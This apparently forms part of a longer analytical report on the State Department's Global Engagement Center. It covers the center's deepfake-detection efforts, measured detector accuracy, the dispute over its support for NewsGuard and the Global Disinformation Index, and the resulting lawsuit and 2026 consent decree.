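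The GEC also built its own detection software. FedScoop's *How the Global Engagement Center hopes to fight deepfakes abroad* describes internal presentations, mostly from 2022 and 2023, that the outlet obtained through a public records request. One algorithm identified social media accounts with AI-generated faces as profile pictures. This was a sensible place to start because someone running hundreds of fake accounts needs hundreds of faces, and investigators can often trace stolen photos with an image search, but generated faces have no original to find.

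Most of the other work was still only planned. In the short term, the staff wanted a model to estimate whether someone had edited a photo in a program such as Photoshop. They also considered automating image searches and building a "meme detection" model to help sort large collections of pictures. In the longer term, they hoped to detect images from Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, and the use of AI in video.

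The GEC studied deepfakes in political discussion in Nicaragua, Russia and Cuba and, according to one of the same presentations, which is undated, found no significant use of them. Another, from February 2023, described deepfakes as not a current concern but recommended looking again in about six months. The GEC may have missed fakes it could not recognize, but the finding is plausible for the time. Chrysidis and colleagues found 1,524 AI-generated images among the posts with notes from 2023 and 5,520 among those from 2025, although part of that increase may reflect the growth of the notes system.

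Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, reviewed the documents for FedScoop and thought the research had been about on par with other work of its time, but by late 2024 was "more or less obsolete". Many earlier fake faces came from generative adversarial networks, in which one model makes images and another is trained to detect them. Newer generators use diffusion, which builds a picture by gradually removing noise. Lyu said diffusion had fixed some of the older method's flaws, so a detector that relied on those flaws would miss the newer images. Audio deepfakes had also become more common. Lyu thought the GEC's basic approach of building detectors and actively searching with them was still sound, if the detectors could keep up with new kinds of fakes.

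When Heilweil and Johnson interviewed Goux in late 2024, the GEC wanted to focus on audio and visual disinformation but was not yet able to. Its main AI tools compared texts to find articles that foreign state media had passed to local outlets with small changes to hide their origin. Goux hoped to work with other agencies on ways to "label, identify and authenticate content", which would have covered both detection and provenance, but the GEC closed within weeks.

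### How well detectors work on real fakes

Chrysidis and colleagues also tested detectors on about 21,700 images from X. Half were AI-generated and half were real photos with misleading captions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three specialist detectors were right 58%, 61% and 62% of the time. Three general-purpose AI models that accept images were right 66% to 70% of the time.

The specialist detectors also did worse on newer images. One of them, RINE, caught 75% of the AI-generated images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. Its false alarm rate hardly changed, which suggests that the newer fakes look more like photographs. One of the researchers had helped develop RINE and another of the three detectors, so had no obvious motive to make them look bad. The researchers labelled the images using users' notes and an AI model. These labels agreed with a manual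 check for 91% of the AI-generated images, so a few of the detectors' apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

Even the best of the three specialists, BFree, would be hard to use for screening. It caught 53% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 28% of the real photos. About 16% of the images with notes were AI-generated, and at that rate only about one in four of BFree's flags would be correct.

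Commercial products can do much better on still images. Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents, most of them in the United States. The best paid image tool, Reality Defender, was right 93.5% of the time. But 86% of the images were fake, so a program that called every image fake would have scored 86%. On video, the best commercial tool scored 77%, below the 82% that a program would have scored by calling every video fake.

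Three detectors built under a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did worst, each labeling more than 80% of the fake images as real. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to narrow training data and partly to age, since the program had ended and the detectors may no longer have been getting updates.

Neither test included audio, but *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) included 56.5 hours of recordings that had circulated in 2024. The leading open-source audio models scored 48% lower on it than on older academic tests, using a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake. Commercial models did better but were less accurate than forensic analysts.

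## The dispute over NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index

NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index rate whole news outlets, including American ones, whereas a deepfake detector checks one file at a time. Advertisers use the ratings to decide where to spend money. Because the GEC was only allowed to counter foreign propaganda, its support for the two organizations became the most contested part of the technology program.

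### What the two organizations sell

Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of The Wall Street Journal, launched NewsGuard, a for-profit New York company, in 2018. Its journalists check each outlet against nine criteria and award all or none of the points for each. According to the House Committee on Small Business, an outlet earns 22 of the 100 points for not repeatedly publishing false content and 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly. The other seven criteria cover matters such as corrections, headlines and disclosure of ownership. An outlet that failed only the two heaviest criteria would score 60, which NewsGuard labels "Credible with Exceptions". Readers can see the scores through a browser extension, and advertisers can license lists of outlets to use or avoid.

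The company's other product, Misinformation Fingerprints, is a database of false claims. Each entry explains why a claim is false and gives examples, keywords and hashtags that software can use to find it elsewhere. The database doesn't score outlets, but NewsGuard's staff collect the claims while rating outlets, so the two products are not entirely separate.

The Global Disinformation Index is a nonprofit that started in Britain and the United States in late 2018. It tries to cut off the advertising money that rewards sites for publishing disinformation. Automated auctions fill much of the advertising space on the web, and a company that licenses the Index's Dynamic Exclusion List stops bidding for space on the listed sites. The Index finds these sites with human reviewers and its own software, Veracity.ai, which covered more than 300,000 web domains by 2021. The list is confidential, so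 an outlet may not know it is listed.

### What the GEC gave them

In August 2020 NewsGuard was one of three winners of a contest that the Pentagon and the State Department held to find ways to detect COVID-19 disinformation. The others were PeakMetrics, which tracks mentions of a topic across media, and Omelas, which maps online information. NewsGuard (2020) announced that it would receive $25,000 for a pilot project with the GEC, and that its entry had offered access to its outlet ratings and its database of false claims.

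Park Advisors paid NewsGuard a $25,000 subaward in November 2020, but the State Department left it off the list it gave the House committee. The list does include $50,000 from a second NewsGuard contract, signed on December 31, 2021, the last day of Park Advisors' award. NewsGuard received $75,000 in total, and NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index together received $175,000. The committee's timeline mislabels both NewsGuard contracts as awards to the Index.

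The second contract paid for two experiments with Truepic and Serelay, companies that verify the authenticity of content. The companies would show some people an authenticity check alone and others the same check with NewsGuard's reliability information, then compare how much each group trusted what it saw. The project concerned Russian disinformation in Venezuelan media, and the test audiences were outside the United States. The committee was suspicious of a figure on a GEC slide, which put 44% of the flagged websites on servers in the United States. But foreign publishers can rent American servers, so the figure doesn't show how many of the sites were American.

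The Index's GEC funding was the $100,000 Paris prize it won in September 2021. Disinfo Cloud's Twitter account also promoted both organizations, reposting a message from the Index in July 2020 and several from NewsGuard in 2021. One of the NewsGuard messages, in December, publicized a deal with the advertising group IPG Mediabrands to rate cable and broadcast news shows.

GEC staff recommended the Index directly to at least one company. When Zoom asked in May 2021 about "lists" of "malign actors", the staff suggested the Index and Hamilton 2.0, a dashboard that tracks foreign state media. The committee thinks the staff meant the Index's exclusion list, which seems likely given the question. The mention of Hamilton 2.0 also suggests that they had foreign actors in mind.

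### The test of December 2020

The three contest winners tested their tools together from December 14, 2020, to January 7, 2021. The main account is The Federalist's *Government-Funded Censor Told State Dept. Its Testing Wouldn’t Focus On U.S. Audiences* by Margot Cleveland, who was lead counsel in the outlet's lawsuit against the State Department. She quotes documents that the department produced in the case, but she chose the passages.

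Under the GEC's plan, PeakMetrics would identify popular and potentially divisive narratives about the US elections, and Omelas would look for evidence that state-sponsored sources were behind them. The two would then assess which narratives were becoming "integrated into domestic messaging", and NewsGuard would provide information on the reliability of the sites that carried them.

The plan worried at least one person at the State Department. GEC staff replied in September 2020 that the test "will NOT focus on US audiences" and that, for this reason, they had not sought legal advice. An official approved the test but asked how staff could tell whether a narrative had entered domestic messaging without analyzing domestic messaging. The plaintiffs found no answer in the emails they received.

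The question was justified, because an American outlet had ended up in the analysis despite the assurance. PeakMetrics' report on the test gave two examples of sources, the Russian state outlet Sputnik and the Texas-based outlet The Blaze. Cleveland writes that the GEC targeted The Blaze, but the passages she quotes don't show that GEC staff chose it as an example or that anyone restricted its content. The companies were building a mock-up of a shared dashboard, and it is unclear whether PeakMetrics regarded The Blaze as a source of disinformation or just as a place where a narrative had appeared.

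### What officials knew

The case against the GEC is stronger for the Paris prize. The Index stated several times in its application that it had worked mainly on English-language content from North America, and that its software was meant to keep advertising money from the sites it identified. The director of the GEC's technology team was a judge. GEC grants officers told committee staff in April 2024 that recipients needed permission to make subawards and that GEC staff had to assess the risk of each one.

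The prize was meant to help the Index work in more languages. But Clare Melford, one of its founders, said it would also strengthen the infrastructure "underpinning all of the GDI's activities", according to The Federalist. If so, the GEC knowingly helped pay for a system that was already cutting the revenue of American sites. The GEC also promoted the ratings to technology companies and other agencies that could apply them to American speech.

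Committee staff also argued more broadly that any rating of a news outlet's credibility involves judgment, so the government should not support one even if the rater tries to be fair. The Index provided good examples of such judgment. By 2021 it defined disinformation to include misleading "adversarial narratives" that could cause harm by undermining trust in science or institutions. In April 2020 it had called for cutting off advertising to fringe sites that promoted the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which the FBI and the Energy Department later judged the most likely origin. It refused to improve the score of UnHerd, a British outlet, citing what it called "anti-LGBTQI+ narratives". In a December 2022 report on American outlets, it rated ten as the riskiest, all of which the committee described as conservative or libertarian.

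The evidence against NewsGuard is weaker. The committee acknowledged that the company was more open about its methods than the Index and treated conservative outlets more fairly. To show bias, the committee's staff collected headlines they considered misleading from outlets that NewsGuard rated highly. The headlines were not a systematic sample, and some look like first reports of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, written when reporters knew only that there had been loud noises.

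The GEC replied in press guidance from March 2023 that Park Advisors had "administered the selection" of the Index. This is a poor defense because a GEC official helped judge the contest and the GEC had to approve the subaward. NewsGuard's second contract similarly records that the parties agreed on its price and scope "with significant input from the GEC". At a House hearing in March 2024, the State Department pointed out that the Index published its report on American outlets after winning the prize. However, the exclusion list had been in use since May 2020.

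The better reply is that the work the GEC paid for was mostly aimed abroad. The Index's prize was for adding Asian languages, and NewsGuard's larger contract concerned Venezuela. NewsGuard also declared in the lawsuit that no State Department money had funded its outlet ratings. That may well be true, but a GEC-funded account advertised ratings of cable news shows. This is hard to reconcile with the government's statement to the court that the GEC had "never funded, promoted, nor encouraged the use of technologies" targeting Americans.

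### From support to lost revenue

The plaintiffs wanted to hold the government responsible for money they lost because of the ratings. To do that, they would have had to show that the GEC's support made the ratings more effective or more widely used, and that advertisers avoided the plaintiffs as a result.

Low ratings can probably cost an outlet money. The Index estimated in a 2022 funding application that the sites on its list had lost $128 million in annual revenue, though it had reason to make its work sound effective. The committee also cites UnHerd's reporting that affected outlets earned 2% to 6% of the advertising revenue expected for their audience.

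It is much less clear that the GEC made a difference. The Index told the Paris judges that it already worked with a dozen advertising technology companies and had halved the number of ad auctions on listed sites in the previous year. The prize was also small next to the Index's other funding, which included about $3.2 million from the British government and $756,923 from the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a nonprofit that Congress largely funds. The Air Force awarded NewsGuard $749,387 in 2021, about ten times what the company got through the GEC.

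Promotion could have mattered more than money, because a State Department recommendation might reassure a cautious customer. The committee notes that NewsGuard's partnerships grew enormously after it announced its work with the government in August 2020. But a pandemic and a presidential election had also made misinformation a more pressing concern for many companies. Neither the committee's report nor Cleveland's article includes the obvious evidence that promotion mattered, such as an email or testimony from an advertiser that adopted a rating because of the GEC.

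The plaintiffs would also have had to rule out other reasons for their losses. The committee itself observed that advertisers were placing fewer ads on news sites in general because they feared controversy. The plaintiffs in the Missouri case had lost because of a similar problem. The Supreme Court found that most of them could not trace particular moderation decisions to government contacts, partly because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate.

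The plaintiffs also claimed that the GEC had exceeded its legal authority. That claim depended more on whether the spending served a foreign purpose than on how well the ratings worked, although they would still have needed an injury of their own to bring it.

### The inquiry and the lawsuit

The dispute became public in February 2023, when the Washington Examiner began a series of articles about the Index. Microsoft soon said it was suspending the service while it reviewed the relationship. NED ended its funding on February 17, saying that its mandate was to work outside the United States and that it wanted to avoid even the appearance of domestic work.

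The Republican-led House Committee on Small Business asked the State Department for award records that June and subpoenaed them a year later. The department estimated that it would need about 21 months to produce everything. The committee's staff published their interim report in September 2024 without most of the documents.

The Daily Wire, The Federalist and the state of Texas sued the State Department in December 2023. In May 2024 Judge Jeremy Kernodle let the case go ahead and refused to move it out of Texas. He also allowed the plaintiffs to collect evidence for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the department. The case ended before he ruled on the injunction or on whether anyone had broken the law.

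By then Trump had returned to office, and the Justice Department was defending a program that his administration had already condemned. The parties filed a proposed settlement on April 1, 2026, and Kernodle signed it a week later. The joint motion to approve the settlement included a list of evidence, but that list is the plaintiffs' account, and no court has tested it.

### What the consent decree requires

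A consent decree is a settlement that a court can enforce. Under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Consent Decree* (2026), which runs until January 31, 2036, the State Department may not:

- use electronic tools to knowingly suppress, demonetize or downgrade the protected speech of Americans or domestic media outlets, or ask others to do so;
- fund, promote or help test rating, fact-checking or media literacy tools that are meant for suppressing, demonetizing or fact-checking such speech;
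- share assessments of such tools, including those the GEC wrote.

Most of these bans depend on what the department intends or how a company markets its product. The two media plaintiffs got broader protection, because the department may not feature a tool on its official website, or share an assessment of it, if the tool merely has the effect of downgrading or fact-checking their speech. Companies that receive future awards must also make reasonable efforts, such as restricting a tool to certain countries, to avoid accidentally affecting American speech.

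The decree still allows much of what the GEC did. The department can develop and use tools internally to identify foreign threats, and it can work with foreign governments against them. It can also recommend tools that help people check the provenance, authenticity or falsity of content from foreign governments and organizations. A trial of a deepfake detector on Russian videos would therefore probably be allowed, but another prize for the Index's exclusion list would be very risky. NewsGuard's database of false claims is a harder case because it covers subjects such as elections and COVID-19, and Americans may repeat the same claims. The department could use the database internally against a foreign campaign, but promoting it to a social media company might break the decree.

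The department had 30 days to notify its employees, contractors and grantees of the terms. It must train them in 2030 and 2035 and send the two media companies a letter every year confirming its compliance. If the plaintiffs suspect a violation, they must give the department at least 60 business days to investigate before returning to court.

The department also agreed to request the removal of Disinfo Cloud's Twitter account and the videos of the Paris contest. Removing them will make the program harder to study, even though the plaintiffs wanted to expose it.

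### What the settlement proves

The Justice Department presented the settlement as proof of wrongdoing. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche described it as "righting the historic wrong" that the Biden administration had committed, and another official said it would stop "the unlawful practices at issue" from happening again.

Renée DiResta (2026) argues in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do…* that the consent decree settles no facts. A consent decree is essentially a contract, she writes, and a defendant normally accepts one to avoid the cost or risk of losing. Here both sides wanted the same account of the Biden years in an official document, so the government had little reason to contest the plaintiffs' claims.

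DiResta is right about the decree, which lists articles whose suppression the media plaintiffs "allege" but contains no finding that the GEC suppressed them. The Justice Department's focus on Biden is misleading, because the NewsGuard contest and the joint test both took place under Trump. But DiResta's argument doesn't clear the GEC, because the Index's application and the emails about the test are evidence whether or not a court ruled on them.

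NewsGuard has since sued the Federal Trade Commission. According to Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), the commission targeted the company because the conservative broadcaster Newsmax disliked its rating. Techdirt openly sides with NewsGuard. The dispute has reached the federal appeals court in Washington, where judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the company had suffered from the commission's investigation and from a merger settlement in the advertising industry, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.
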